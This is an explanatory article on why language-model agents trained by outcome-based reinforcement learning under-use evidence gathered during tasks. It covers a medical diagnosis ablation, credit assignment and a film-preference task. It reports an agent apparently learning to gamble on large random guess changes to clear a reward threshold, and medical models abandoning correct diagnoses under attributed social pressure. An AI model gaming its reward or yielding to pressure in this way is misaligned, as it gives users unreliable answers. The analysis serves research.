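# Interaction under-utilisation: why language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning come to rely on early context and ignore new evidence

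## How an agent should learn from evidence during a task, and how it is trained

Language-model agents use a large language model to work through a task by acting and reading the results. Interaction under-utilisation occurs when an agent's final answer depends little on what it found out along the way. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) named the pattern in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and rewarded only the final result. Their trained medical agent scored higher than the untrained one, but its score fell less when they removed the patient's replies, and it kept more closely to its first judgement. They attribute this to what they call information self-locking, in which poor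 questioning and poor use of the answers each keep the other from improving. It remains an open question whether reinforcement learning causes the neglect or only exposes a weakness the model already had, and some kinds of reinforcement learning may even cure it.

### A medical agent and its patient

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt how they act. In practice, a language-model agent is a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts and runs its tools. The model writes text, the harness carries out any action in it and adds the result to the model's next prompt, and the loop repeats until a stopping condition is met.

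The running example is medical and is adapted from *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark made by cutting up exam-style patient records that each end in a multiple-choice question. The agent plays the doctor's assistant and starts with the patient's age, gender and main complaint, while a second program plays the patient and holds the full record. One record describes a 40-year-old woman who has trouble falling asleep, little appetite and constant tiredness. Only by asking can the agent learn that she also feels hopeless, concentrates poorly, has lost 8.8 lb and drinks wine in place of meals. The record's original question is about treatment, but in the running example the agent has to choose among four diagnoses, A to D.

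A turn consists of one question from the agent and the patient's reply. The reply is feedback, which the agent reads during the consultation, unlike the reward, which the training algorithm uses after the consultation has ended. The agent's early context is everything it has before the first reply (the short history, the question and the four options). Its belief at a given turn is its estimate of how likely each diagnosis is. To make this belief visible, Zou and colleagues alternate rounds in which the agent asks a single question with rounds in which it writes down a revised support score for each of four hypotheses.

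### What a good update looks like

The agent sees only replies that depend on the true diagnosis, not the diagnosis itself. This is called partial observability. Zou and colleagues split the agent's job in this setting into two parts. Action selection is choosing what to ask next, given the current belief, and it determines what evidence can arrive. Belief tracking is revising the belief after the reply. They use "belief" as a tool of analysis and do not assume that the model stores four probabilities anywhere.

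An agent should update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the new evidence and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the early context leaves the four diagnoses, A to D, equally likely at 0.25 each. The agent asks about a symptom, and the patient has it. If 80% of patients with A have this symptom, against 20% of patients with B, C or D, the product is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for A and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for each of the others. Dividing by the total of 0.35 gives A a probability of 4/7, and B, C and D 1/7 each. Only the four-to-one ratio between the likelihoods matters, so likelihoods of 40% and 10% would have given the same probabilities.

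| Belief | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bayesian update | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Stubborn update | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Over-eager update | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The stubborn agent in the table treats the reply as only 1.2 times as likely under A, while the over-eager agent treats it as a hundred times as likely.

An agent that overreacts to early evidence can later look stubborn. Suppose a second, independent reply is four times as likely under B as under any of the others. The correct belief is now 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for each of the others. An agent that jumped to 0.97 for A after the first reply still gives A about 0.94, even if it weighs the second reply correctly. Its belief hardly moves from the second turn on because of the mistake it made at the first.

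A small change in belief can also be right. If the opening history had already justified 0.9 for A, the same reply in favour of B should lower A only to about 0.82. So an agent that sticks to its first judgement may be ignoring the patient, or it may have started with an informative history. Belief consistency, a score for how closely an agent keeps to its earlier judgement, is not enough on its own to distinguish these cases.

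Good belief tracking can't make up for a badly chosen question. If each answer is equally likely under all four diagnoses, the correct belief stays at 0.25 for each diagnosis.

### Training on the final result

Nobody programs Bayes' rule into such an agent. In outcome-based reinforcement learning the agent runs through many consultations, and each one earns a single reward at the end, typically 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that decisions that went with better results become more probable. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimate of the direction of that adjustment, the policy gradient:

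$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, takes action a_t in situation s_t. The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make the action more likely, and the estimated advantage Â_t sets the size and sign of that change. The 𝔼 averages over the sampled decisions.

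The advantage measures how much better or worse than expected a decision turned out. Suppose that, at some point in a consultation, the agent would reach the right diagnosis 50% of the time on average, and 70% of the time after asking about weight loss. The advantage of asking about weight loss is then 0.2. The algorithm never observes those percentages, so it has to estimate the advantage from one consultation and one reward.

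*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which estimates the advantage of a decision with a second model, called the critic. The critic learns to predict the final reward from any point in an episode. (PPO also clips its updates so that no single step changes the agent too much.) With the settings Zou and colleagues used, the estimated advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before the decision. If the critic predicts 0.5 and the diagnosis turns out right, earning a reward of 1, the estimated advantage is +0.5.

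Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does not use a critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it partly to save computing resources. The agent makes several attempts at the same case. To score each attempt, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Zou and colleagues sampled three attempts per case. If one of the three succeeds, the mean is 1/3 and the standard deviation about 0.47, so the successful attempt scores about +1.41 and the two failures about −0.71 each. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's score. When all three succeed or all three fail, the scores are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

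GRPO is the more common choice, according to Wolfe's *Agentic RL*, though the developers of the model GLM-5.2 went back to PPO with a critic for long tasks.

### Why one reward says little about which turn helped

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions deserve credit or blame for a result. It gets harder as episodes get longer. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) puts agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns, and notes that when credit is assigned to an episode as a whole, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

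*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for a red cylinder under one of four cups, lifting one cup at a time. It lifts cups 1 and 3 and does not find the cylinder, so cups 2 and 4 are equally likely. Two attempts make these same lifts and then guess, one choosing cup 2 and the other cup 4. The cylinder is under cup 4, so GRPO rewards the lifts in the second attempt and penalises the identical lifts in the first. The lucky guess also earns the same reward as an answer from an agent that had lifted a third cup and knew where the cylinder was.

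Some of this is noise that averages out. Over thousands of consultations, a decisive question precedes a correct diagnosis more often than a pointless one does, so the policy gradient reinforces the decisive question more. But if the agent ignores the answer, asking the question does not raise its chance of success, and averaging over more consultations will not give the question credit.

*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about GRPO for agents that answer questions by searching a text collection. Within a group of attempts at one question, the total advantage of the attempts that retrieved a passage containing the answer is proportional to their accuracy minus the accuracy of the other attempts. In a group of eight attempts where four found such a passage, if three of those four answer correctly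 and one of the other four does, the four that found it receive a total advantage of +2. If two in each set answer correctly, the total is zero. The difference in accuracy shrinks, and may reverse, when the model can often guess the answer from memory or misreads what it retrieves.

The identity covers only summed advantages, and the full gradient depends on more than that, but the effect is not small in practice. Liu and colleagues examined a run with Search-R1, a standard recipe for training search agents. Of the search tokens leading up to the first passage that contained the answer, between 38% and 51% belonged to attempts that went on to answer wrongly, so training lowered the probability of searches that had worked.

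### Three ways to waste evidence

Suppose the woman's weight loss points clearly to diagnosis B, but the agent answers A. It may never have asked about her weight, which would be a failure to seek evidence, a problem of action selection. Li and colleagues found that the models they tested never asked for more information unless the prompt explicitly offered the option. An agent also fails to seek evidence when it asks many questions but already has the answers to them.

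In other cases, the agent asks and the patient mentions the weight loss, but the agent does not update its belief. This failure to absorb evidence is a fault in belief tracking. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes it in agents that carry out household tasks in a text simulation. One agent's observation lists a knife on the table, but the agent reasons that it still needs to find a knife and goes off to search for one. Such lapses occurred both in agents guided only by a prompt and in agents trained by reinforcement learning, so training on rewards cannot be the only source.

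In the remaining case the agent asks, moves its belief to B, and answers A anyway. This failure to act on evidence is called the "knowing-doing gap". *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured it by checking whether a model that had correctly calculated the best option then chose it. Sin and colleagues had agents write down which answers were still possible before each action. When the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own list still held several answers, untrained models committed to one between 3% and 68% of the time, depending on the model and task. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, report three cases in a simple maze where the model correctly stated that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

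In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) put four models in charge of a simulated importer's stock for 26 weeks, with hidden troubles such as a congested port. The models named 84–88% of the troubles in their written reasons, usually within a week of onset. Two of the four still finished with higher costs than a fixed ordering rule that uses no warning signs. Some losses came from ordering too little too late and others from paying too much for protection, so a correct diagnosis can lead to overreaction as well as inaction.

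Zou and colleagues' scheme separates seeking evidence from absorbing it but leaves out acting on it, because their formal account makes the expected reward depend only on the final belief. Failures at these three steps can look the same from outside. An agent that never asked about the weight loss, one that heard about it but did not update, and one that updated but ignored its own conclusion all answer A, as they would have if the patient had said nothing. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) found that agents come across planted solutions to their tasks far more often than they use them, but that finding alone does not show whether the agents failed to understand what they saw or understood it and did not act on it. Telling these failures apart requires some measure of the agent's belief after the reply and before the answer.

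## Removing the feedback: the medical diagnosis experiment

Zou and colleagues tested how much their medical agent depended on the patient's replies by running it once with normal replies and once with every reply replaced by "Unknown". They did this feedback ablation both before and after training. The drop in accuracy should show roughly how much the agent's accuracy depended on the replies. After training, the drop was about half as large as before.

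### The consultation and the ablation

The experiment uses an adapted version of MediQ, a benchmark by Li and colleagues. The larger of its two question sets, MedQA, has 10,178 cases for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. In the original benchmark, the agent decides at each turn whether to ask another question or answer. Zou and colleagues replaced this with a stricter protocol.

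The agent always alternates between asking a question and revising its scores, and the prompt forbids compound or repeated questions. Its four support scores each start at 0.5, stay between 0 and 1, and need not sum to one. A consultation lasts at most eight turns.

Zou and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as agents. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, plays the patient. In a normal consultation, the patient can reply "Unknown" when it cannot answer a question, so the reply used in the ablation is not new to the agent. In the ablated consultation, the agent asks the 40-year-old woman about her weight, her mood and her drinking, and gets "Unknown" each time. It must still revise its scores after each reply and give a diagnosis at the end.

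| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with normal replies (%) | 41.25 | 61.00 | +19.75 |
| Accuracy with every reply "Unknown" (%) | 30.50 | 55.50 | +25.00 |
| Loss from removing the replies (points) | 10.75 | 5.50 | −5.25 |
| Belief consistency | 78.7 | 92.8 | +14.1 |

### Where the training gain came from

Training raised accuracy by 19.75 points when the patient answered normally and by 25 points when the patient said nothing useful. The 25-point gain cannot have come from reading replies better, because the replies in that condition gave the agent no useful information. After training, normal replies added 5.25 points less to accuracy than they had before.

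The 25 points must come from what the agent had at the start, which includes more than the patient's history. Li and colleagues gave models only the question and its four options, with no patient information. GPT-3.5 answered 36.7% of the MedQA questions correctly and Llama-3-70B 46.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Adding age, gender and main complaint raised these scores to 45.6% and 58.5%. With little information, the models tended to choose the most common option. An agent trained on thousands of such questions can get better at exploiting the wording and the options as well as the history, and an outcome reward is the same whichever of these led to the correct answer.

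So the ablation is good evidence that most of the improvement did not depend on the patient's replies, but it does not settle whether the trained agent ignores them. Suppose the opening history is now enough for the agent to give diagnosis B a probability of 0.6, whereas the untrained agent could not tell which diagnosis was likely. A reply that is four times as likely under B as under the others should then raise B to 0.86. An agent that makes exactly this update has used the reply correctly, but removing the reply would not lower its accuracy, because it would have answered B anyway.

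An agent that makes better first judgements also leaves fewer errors for the replies to correct. Before training, 69.5% of the diagnoses were wrong without replies, and real replies removed a net 10.75 points of that, or 15% of the errors. After training, 44.5% were wrong without replies, and real replies removed a net 5.50 points, or 12% of the errors. As a share of errors, the value of the replies therefore fell by a fifth, whereas in percentage points it fell by about half. The decline is also large when measured in odds (the number of right answers per wrong one), which replies multiplied by 1.6 before training and by 1.25 after. The four accuracies alone cannot determine which scale is right.

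### Other reasons for a smaller loss

The untrained agent's accuracy of 30.50% looks suspiciously low, perhaps partly because of the protocol. The prompt tells the agent to base each revision on its latest question and the reply. An agent that follows this literally and receives only "Unknown" should leave all four scores at 0.5 and end the consultation with a four-way tie. Its accuracy would then be close to chance, no matter how much it could have inferred from the opening history. Training on the final result rewards the agent for using the opening history in its scores anyway. That would raise accuracy without replies and shrink the drop caused by removing them, even if the agent's handling of real replies stayed the same.

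A simple check is to ask the untrained agent for a diagnosis from the opening history alone, with no consultation. If it scored 39%, say, then real replies added only about two points to its accuracy before training, and their value did not fall with training. This is plausible, because Li and colleagues found that models given the option to ask questions were less accurate than when they answered at once from the same opening information, by 11.3% in relative terms on average. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 45.6% to 42.2%.

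Empty replies can also lower accuracy themselves. When Li and colleagues deleted the unanswerable questions and their replies from GPT-3.5's consultations, accuracy rose by 2 points, and deleting repeated questions had about the same effect. Deleting the repeats and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph raised it by 5.7 points. Answering every question with "Unknown" therefore removes evidence and adds clutter. If training teaches the agent to ignore clutter, which would be an improvement, the ablation will lower its accuracy less.

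The trained agent may instead ask worse questions. If the patient cannot answer them, or the answers do not bear on the diagnosis, replacing the replies with "Unknown" changes little. Suppose a decisive reply raises the chance of a right diagnosis by 20 points. An agent that obtains one in 54% of its consultations would lose about 10.75 points in the ablation, and an agent that obtains one in 27.5% would lose 5.50. Both could be updating perfectly by Bayes' rule. This would still count as interaction under-utilisation, and it would fit half of the self-locking account, which holds that both questioning and updating are weak. But the agent would be failing at action selection rather than ignoring new evidence. The ablation cannot separate questioning from updating, but Zou and colleagues' training curves on MediQ track each one separately.

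Finally, the ablation measures how much an agent's accuracy depends on the replies it collects, not how strongly it resists correction. "Unknown" never contradicts the agent's current belief, so keeping that belief is correct and doesn't show how the agent would treat contrary evidence. An agent could strongly resist correction and still lose accuracy when the replies are removed, for instance if it accepted every reply that supported its first judgement and dismissed the rest.

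### What the belief consistency score can mean

The second piece of evidence, the rise in belief consistency from 78.7 to 92.8, seems to be a more direct sign of stubbornness. But Zou and colleagues give no formula for the score in either the published paper or its first version.

The meaning of the trained agent's score of 92.8 depends heavily on the formula. One natural reading is that 92.8% of consultations end with the same leading diagnosis they started with, so the leader differs in the other 7.2%. The score could also be the percentage of individual updates that leave the leading diagnosis in place. Eight updates give seven chances to switch, so if switches were independent, the leader would change at least once in 41% of consultations. A third option is to treat the four diagnosis scores as a vector and measure cosine similarity, which can stay high even when the leading diagnosis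 changes. If the scores go from (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5), the leader switches from A to B, but the cosine similarity is 0.99.

Suppose the first reading is right and accuracy without replies is a fair stand-in for the accuracy of the first judgement. Before training, the agent changed its diagnosis in 21.3% of consultations, for a net gain of 10.75 points, or about half a correct diagnosis per change. After training, it changed its diagnosis in 7.2%, for a net gain of 5.50 points, or about three quarters of a correct diagnosis per change. On these assumptions, the trained agent revises less often and gains more per revision, as a competent doctor with a better first impression would. The assumptions may well be wrong, but they fit the reported figures at least as well as the assumption that higher consistency means worse updating.

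Better first judgements alone would raise consistency, since an agent that is initially right in 55.50% of cases has less reason to change its judgement than one that is right in 30.50%. The score also depends on which consultations it includes, because perfect consistency is ideal when the patient says only "Unknown".

### Which model, and how many cases

It is unclear which trained agent scored 61.00%. In Zou and colleagues' main results, the Qwen agent trained with plain PPO scores 50.50% on MediQ and the Llama agent 63.50%. The closest match is 61.25%, from a Qwen agent trained with their own remedy, which reweights the advantage using labels for good questions and good updates. The untrained scores also differ, at 39.00% for Qwen and 35.25% for Llama in the main results and 41.25% in the ablation.

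Because the agent's output involves random sampling, a fresh run of the same untrained model could easily differ by 2.25 points. The 10.5-point gap between 50.50% and 61.00% is too wide for sampling to explain. Zou and colleagues attribute the ablation result to outcome-based reinforcement learning, so it most likely comes from a plain training run that the main results do not include. That could be a different PPO run or checkpoint, or one of the Qwen agents they trained with GRPO or the related algorithm GSPO.

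The interpretation depends on which agent was ablated. If it was the agent trained with the remedy, the ablation found lower dependence on the patient in the agent the remedy was supposed to fix. On MediQ, the remedy's labels also reward the agent for keeping its lead or deficit on the true diagnosis unchanged after an "Unknown" reply, which would prepare it for the ablation. If it was the plain PPO agent with Qwen, the figures cannot be combined, because that agent scored 50.50% with replies, less than the 55.50% the ablated agent scored without them.

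The public code does not settle any of this. The group's repository accompanies an earlier paper, *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026, the repository's front page listed the self-locking code as still to be added. It had data and scripts for circuit puzzles, film preferences and customer service, but not for MediQ.

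The number of test cases is also missing, but it is very likely 400. All four accuracies in the ablation are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, as are the eight MediQ scores for Qwen and Llama in the main results. With 800 cases, about half the scores should have fallen between those multiples. On 400 cases, the ablation's four accuracies correspond to 165, 122, 244 and 222 correct diagnoses. Without the replies, the untrained agent got 43 fewer cases right and the trained agent 22 fewer, a difference of 21 cases.

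Li and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.4 points for scores on roughly 1,270 cases, which corresponds to 2.5 points on 400. The contrast of 5.25 points combines four such scores, p₁ to p₄. If they were independent, its standard error would be

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i(1-p_i)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.939}{400}} \approx 0.048,$$

or 4.8 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from −4.2 to 14.7 points, so the data would be compatible with no change in dependence and even with a small increase.

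This is too pessimistic if the agent faced the same cases with and without replies, because much of the variation between cases then cancels. How much cancels depends on how often removing the replies changes whether the diagnosis is right. In the most favourable case, where real replies never spoil a diagnosis the agent would have got right without them, the interval is 1.5 to 9.0 points, treating the two agents' losses as independent. If removing the replies changed the outcome in 25% of cases before training and 15% after, the interval would be −0.8 to 11.3 points. Zou and colleagues could settle which applies by releasing the results for each case.

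The 25-point rise in accuracy without replies is much more certain. Even if the scores are treated as independent, its interval is 18 to 32 points. None of these intervals includes differences between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning, so a second or third run would help more than refining the calculation on the first. Adding test cases would be easier because it requires no retraining. With all 1,273 MedQA test cases, the interval of −0.8 to 11.3 would narrow to about 1.8 to 8.7 if the contrast stayed the same.

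### Stronger versions of the test

The experiment should first add two baselines that Li and colleagues already used: accuracy from the opening history alone and accuracy from the full record. The difference between them is how much accuracy a given model could gain from a perfect set of questions. It was about 10 points for GPT-3.5 and about 26 for Llama-3-70B, so a loss of 5.50 points would be about half of the possible gain for GPT-3.5 but only about a fifth for Llama-3-70B. Reporting the benefit of the replies as a fraction of this difference, before and after training, would show whether the trained agent leaves more of the available information unused. The best questioning strategy that Li and colleagues tried achieved about half of the possible gain.

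An experiment can separate poor questions from poor updating by supplying the evidence instead of letting the agent collect it. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) does this with MINT, a benchmark that delivers a clinical case over several turns without losing any of its information. The findings the model receives do not depend on what it writes. Giving the medical agent the same replies before and after training would keep any difference in its questions from affecting the evidence it receives.

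In *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark of patients with more than one condition, a decision tree asks the questions, each time choosing the one that most reduces uncertainty about the diagnoses, and the model only has to read the answers. GPT-5.6 still had trouble with patients who had two diagnoses, even when it could read the full record. A fixed classifier recovered both diagnoses exactly from the same record in most cases, so the evidence was sufficient and GPT-5.6 failed to use it.

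One can also keep the agent's own questions and change only how the replies are presented. *TurnFlow* (2026) takes conversations in which a model consistently fails and puts all the user's facts and constraints, along with the final question, into a single prompt. The model can then solve a substantial proportion of these cases, while cases it always passed are largely unaffected. For the medical agent, one could present all the replies from a failed consultation together. If the agent now gets the diagnosis right, its questions were good enough. If it still fails, either the questions were poor or it lacks the medical knowledge to interpret the answers, and the full-record baseline helps to tell which.

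A finer version of the experiment tests one reply at a time. Zou and colleagues use it in the labels for their training remedy. They take the agent's scores before a reply, have it update once on the real reply and once on "unknown", and compare how far the scores move. Both updates start from the same scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of that reply. Running this test on the agent before and after training would measure responsiveness far more directly than accuracy at the end of a consultation does. But the test measures only how far the scores move, so one would also have to check that they move towards the right diagnosis.

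None of these tests gives the agent evidence against its view. A further test could do this by taking the patient's replies from the record of a different patient, one with a similar opening history whose diagnosis is another of the four options. An agent that uses the replies should choose the other diagnosis, so its accuracy on the original case should drop well below its accuracy with "Unknown" replies. If the agent ignores the replies, its accuracy should barely change. The table shows the expected results for three agents that the original ablation cannot tell apart.

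| Agent | Every reply "Unknown" | Replies from a patient with another diagnosis | Decisive replies supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores replies | Small loss | Small loss | Small gain |
| Good first judgement, correct updates | Small loss | Large loss | Gain where the first judgement was wrong |
| Poor questions, correct updates | Small loss | Small loss | Large gain |

The contradictory evidence has to be strong enough to justify a change of diagnosis. Suppose the opening history gives diagnosis A a probability of 0.9 and the other three diagnoses share the rest equally. A is then 27 times as likely as B. Two independent replies that each favour B over A by four to one multiply B's odds relative to A by only 16, so A is still more likely, and B overtakes it only after a third such reply. If the test used only one or two contrary replies, an agent that correctly kept A would be marked wrong.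 Swapped replies may also clash with the opening history, and an agent could reasonably distrust them, so the two records must be matched carefully.

Whatever replies the model receives, the results should be split by whether its first judgement was right. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, did this for seven medical models that had already seen all the evidence in MINT's 1,035 cases. They asked each model for a diagnosis, then told it that somebody else favoured a different, incorrect one. The message contained no new clinical findings, so a model with the right diagnosis had no good reason to give it up. Many did, especially when the opinion was attributed to experienced clinicians. On one set of dermatology cases, Med42-70B finished with 14.1% accuracy when the advice was attributed to clinicians and 71.7% when the same advice was attributed to medically untrained neighbours.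 A higher belief consistency score would have been an improvement in the clinicians' case.

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) finds a similar failure to distinguish good suggestions from bad in models that first decline to answer. When these models abandon that position, they often adopt correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, so their flexibility does not mean they use information well. Fang and colleagues also describe a benchmark, MED-STRESS, that tests whether models keep initially correct answers under sustained pressure and revise initially wrong ones when given valid corrective evidence.

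Tests of Zou and colleagues' agent should report the share of wrong first judgements that it corrects after real replies, and the share of right ones that it changes to wrong ones. If training makes the agent correct fewer wrong judgements, it has become worse at learning from the patient. If training only makes it change fewer right judgements to wrong ones, the rise in consistency is a gain. Measuring both shares takes more cases than the original ablation used, since an agent that starts out right in 55.50% of 400 cases has only 178 wrong first judgements to correct.

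## Training curves: rewards rise while information gathering does not

The feedback ablation cannot distinguish poor questions from poor updating on the answers, so Zou and colleagues also scored the two skills separately throughout training. They did this on MediQ and on a task where the agent must work out a user's taste in films. Reward rose on both tasks, but the agent's questions did not become more informative.

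### Estimating a user's preferences

In the preference-estimation task, the agent sees a list of films with known scores on several attributes. The user has a hidden weight between 0 and 1 for each attribute, and the agent has to estimate these weights, starting from a guess of 0.5 for each. At each turn, it picks two films and some of the attributes, and asks whether the user prefers the first film on those attributes alone. A simple program answers "Yes", "No" or "Equal", and the agent revises its guess.

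Suppose the agent asks about action and humour, and the user prefers whichever film has the higher weighted total.

| Film | Action | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Comparing P with Q is informative because each film scores higher on one attribute. The user prefers P only if 0.4 times the action weight exceeds 0.3 times the humour weight. If all pairs of weights were equally likely beforehand, a "Yes" rules out 37.5% of them. The average of the remaining pairs, 0.65 for action and 0.40 for humour, is a sensible new guess.

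The agent learns nothing from comparing P with R, because P is better on both attributes and the user prefers it whatever the weights are. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid such "dominance pairs".

In the restricted version, each question covers only two or three attributes. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its final guess beats the starting guess by more than 0.03 in cosine similarity to the true weights, and 0 otherwise. In the full version, each question covers all six or eight attributes, and the reward grows with the improvement.

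### Scoring questions and updates separately

For action selection in the film task, a question scores 1 if each film beats the other on at least one of the chosen attributes, and 0 otherwise, so P against Q scores 1 and P against R scores 0. The score is rough because a question that scores 1 does so again when repeated. A pair also scores 1 when one film is far ahead on one attribute and slightly behind on another, even though the answer is almost certain.

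The belief-tracking score is the change in cosine similarity between the agent's guess and the true weights. When the user answers "Yes", the agent might sensibly move its guess from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.65, 0.40). If the true weights are 0.9 for action and 0.3 for humour, this raises the similarity from 0.89 to 0.97. But if both true weights are 0.8, the user still answers "Yes", and the same update lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.97. A single negative score therefore doesn't prove that the agent misread the reply, and only averages over many turns are very informative.

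In MediQ, the action-selection score is the number of clinical facts in a reply that the patient had not already revealed. Asking the 40-year-old woman about her weight scores 1 the first time and 0 if repeated. Decisive and irrelevant facts count equally. The belief-tracking score is the change in the agent's margin, defined as its support for the right diagnosis minus its support for the strongest rival. If diagnosis B is right and the agent raises its support for B from 0.5 to 0.7 while leaving the others at 0.5, the score is +0.2.

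These changes add up to the final margin, because all four diagnoses start at 0.5. An agent that ignores the patient's replies and gradually raises B based on the opening history therefore scores as well as one that raises B because of the weight loss. So the belief-tracking score in MediQ can overstate how much the agent learns from replies.

### Higher reward without better questions

When Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MediQ and the two-attribute film task, reward rose on both. Belief tracking improved only a little, and action selection stayed flat or got worse.

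At the end of plain PPO training, the agent's average action-selection score on the three-attribute film task was 0.049. Taken as a proportion, this means only about 5% of its questions were informative. Two films picked at random would offer a trade-off, and so make an informative question, 75% of the time if the films' attribute scores are independent. Zou and colleagues also describe these scores as critiques, the +1 and −1 labels used in their remedy. If the score is an average of those labels, 52% of the questions were informative, which is still worse than random choice. GPT-5 also gave the agent's questions a low score, 0.177, when marking them against a rubric.

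Reward could still rise because lucky guesses can earn it in the restricted task. The average belief-tracking score on the three-attribute version was −0.005, so a typical update moved the guess slightly away from the truth. Even so, 18.3% of episodes earned the reward, up from 10% before training. An agent that makes large random changes to its guess will sometimes pass the threshold, and the reward doesn't penalise it for ending up far from the truth when it misses. Training may therefore have taught the agent to gamble on large changes.

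The feedback ablation suggests that the agent in MediQ can increase its reward by making better use of the opening history and the answer options. Its action-selection score after training was 0.222. If that is the number of new facts per question, the agent learned fewer than two facts in a consultation of eight questions, which would help explain why removing the replies had so little effect on its performance.

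In the full version of the film task, which has eight attributes, a random pair of films offers a trade-off more than 99% of the time, so even randomly chosen questions are almost always informative. On this version, the same PPO training raised the average reward from 2.67 to 30.52 for Qwen and from 3.14 to 55.21 for Llama. On the three-attribute task, Qwen gained only about 8 points and Llama fell from 12.33 to 11.00. This fits the idea that outcome rewards teach an agent to use evidence when it doesn't have to seek that evidence out.

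But the two versions calculate reward differently, so their gains are not directly comparable. The six-attribute setting is also an exception. Random questions there are still informative about 97% of the time, yet Llama's reward rose only from 5.70 to 6.00, so plentiful evidence is evidently not enough on its own.

### Giving the same replies to a better updater

Zou and colleagues next examined why training failed to reinforce good questions. They kept the agent's questions and the replies fixed and replaced only the part that updates the belief, using a hand-written rule in the film task and a frontier language model in MediQ. When the agent made its own updates, the action-selection score correlated weakly with the final reward. The correlation was substantially higher with the stronger updater. Their second observation is that weak belief tracking hides the value of informative questions.

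If the stronger updater had run the whole consultation, it would also have changed what the agent asked. Because the questions and replies were the same, any difference in the outcome has to come from the updating.

Suppose a decisive question would raise the chance of a right diagnosis from 25% to 60% if the agent always used the reply. If the agent uses the reply only one time in five, asking raises the chance to just 32%, a gain of 7 percentage points instead of 35. Detecting a difference a fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many consultations, so it is much harder for the training algorithm to learn that the question was worth asking.

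The correlation pools different patients, so other explanations are possible. A patient with a fuller record may both reveal more facts per question and be easier to diagnose, which would produce a correlation even if asking the same patient better questions made little difference. Training depends on how much better questions help with the same patient, so a better test would rerun the same patient's case with good and bad questions.

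The MediQ swap also changes medical knowledge as well as updating, because a frontier model has more of that knowledge than a model with 7 billion parameters. The film task avoids this problem because its hand-written rule needs only the film scores and the user's replies.

The swap also doesn't show that training weakened the agent's updating. Repeating the swap on the untrained agent would help show whether it did. If the stronger updater makes as much difference there, the agent's updating was already weak before training, and reinforcement learning did not fix it.

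### Other training algorithms

Zou and colleagues also observed self-locking when they trained agents with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that applies probability ratios and clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens. They conclude that sampling more attempts at the same case may not be enough to solve the problem, even though comparing attempts might make good questions easier to identify.

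With only three attempts per case, however, many groups provide no learning signal because every attempt fails. At a 15% success rate, which untrained Qwen achieves on the two-attribute film task, this happens 61% of the time, compared with 7% for groups of 16. The GRPO and GSPO runs also lasted only 100 steps, half as long as the PPO runs. Self-locking therefore isn't unique to PPO, but the results give little indication of what would happen with much larger groups.

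### Less exploration or neglected evidence?

Other researchers have also seen agents' behaviour narrow in training. An agent that behaves more narrowly can still be using new evidence. For example, a doctor who always asks about mood after hearing about weight loss is predictable, but is still responding to what the patient said.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, trained agents on simulated household tasks and online shopping and measured the entropy of the agents' actions, which is higher when an agent varies its choices more. Reasoning before acting lowered this entropy, an effect they call "exploration contraction". In training with GRPO, the smaller of their two models completed 72.8% of the household tasks when it reasoned first and 83.6% when it acted directly. Their method, ActRe, therefore has the agent act before it reasons in the first stage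 of training, then switches to the usual order of reasoning first.

This is evidence only of reduced exploration. Once an agent has decided through reasoning to open the fridge, its next action is less uncertain, and that reasoning may have been based on careful attention to what it observed in the room. The comparison is also between agents that reason and agents that don't, so it doesn't show that training makes an agent less responsive to new evidence.

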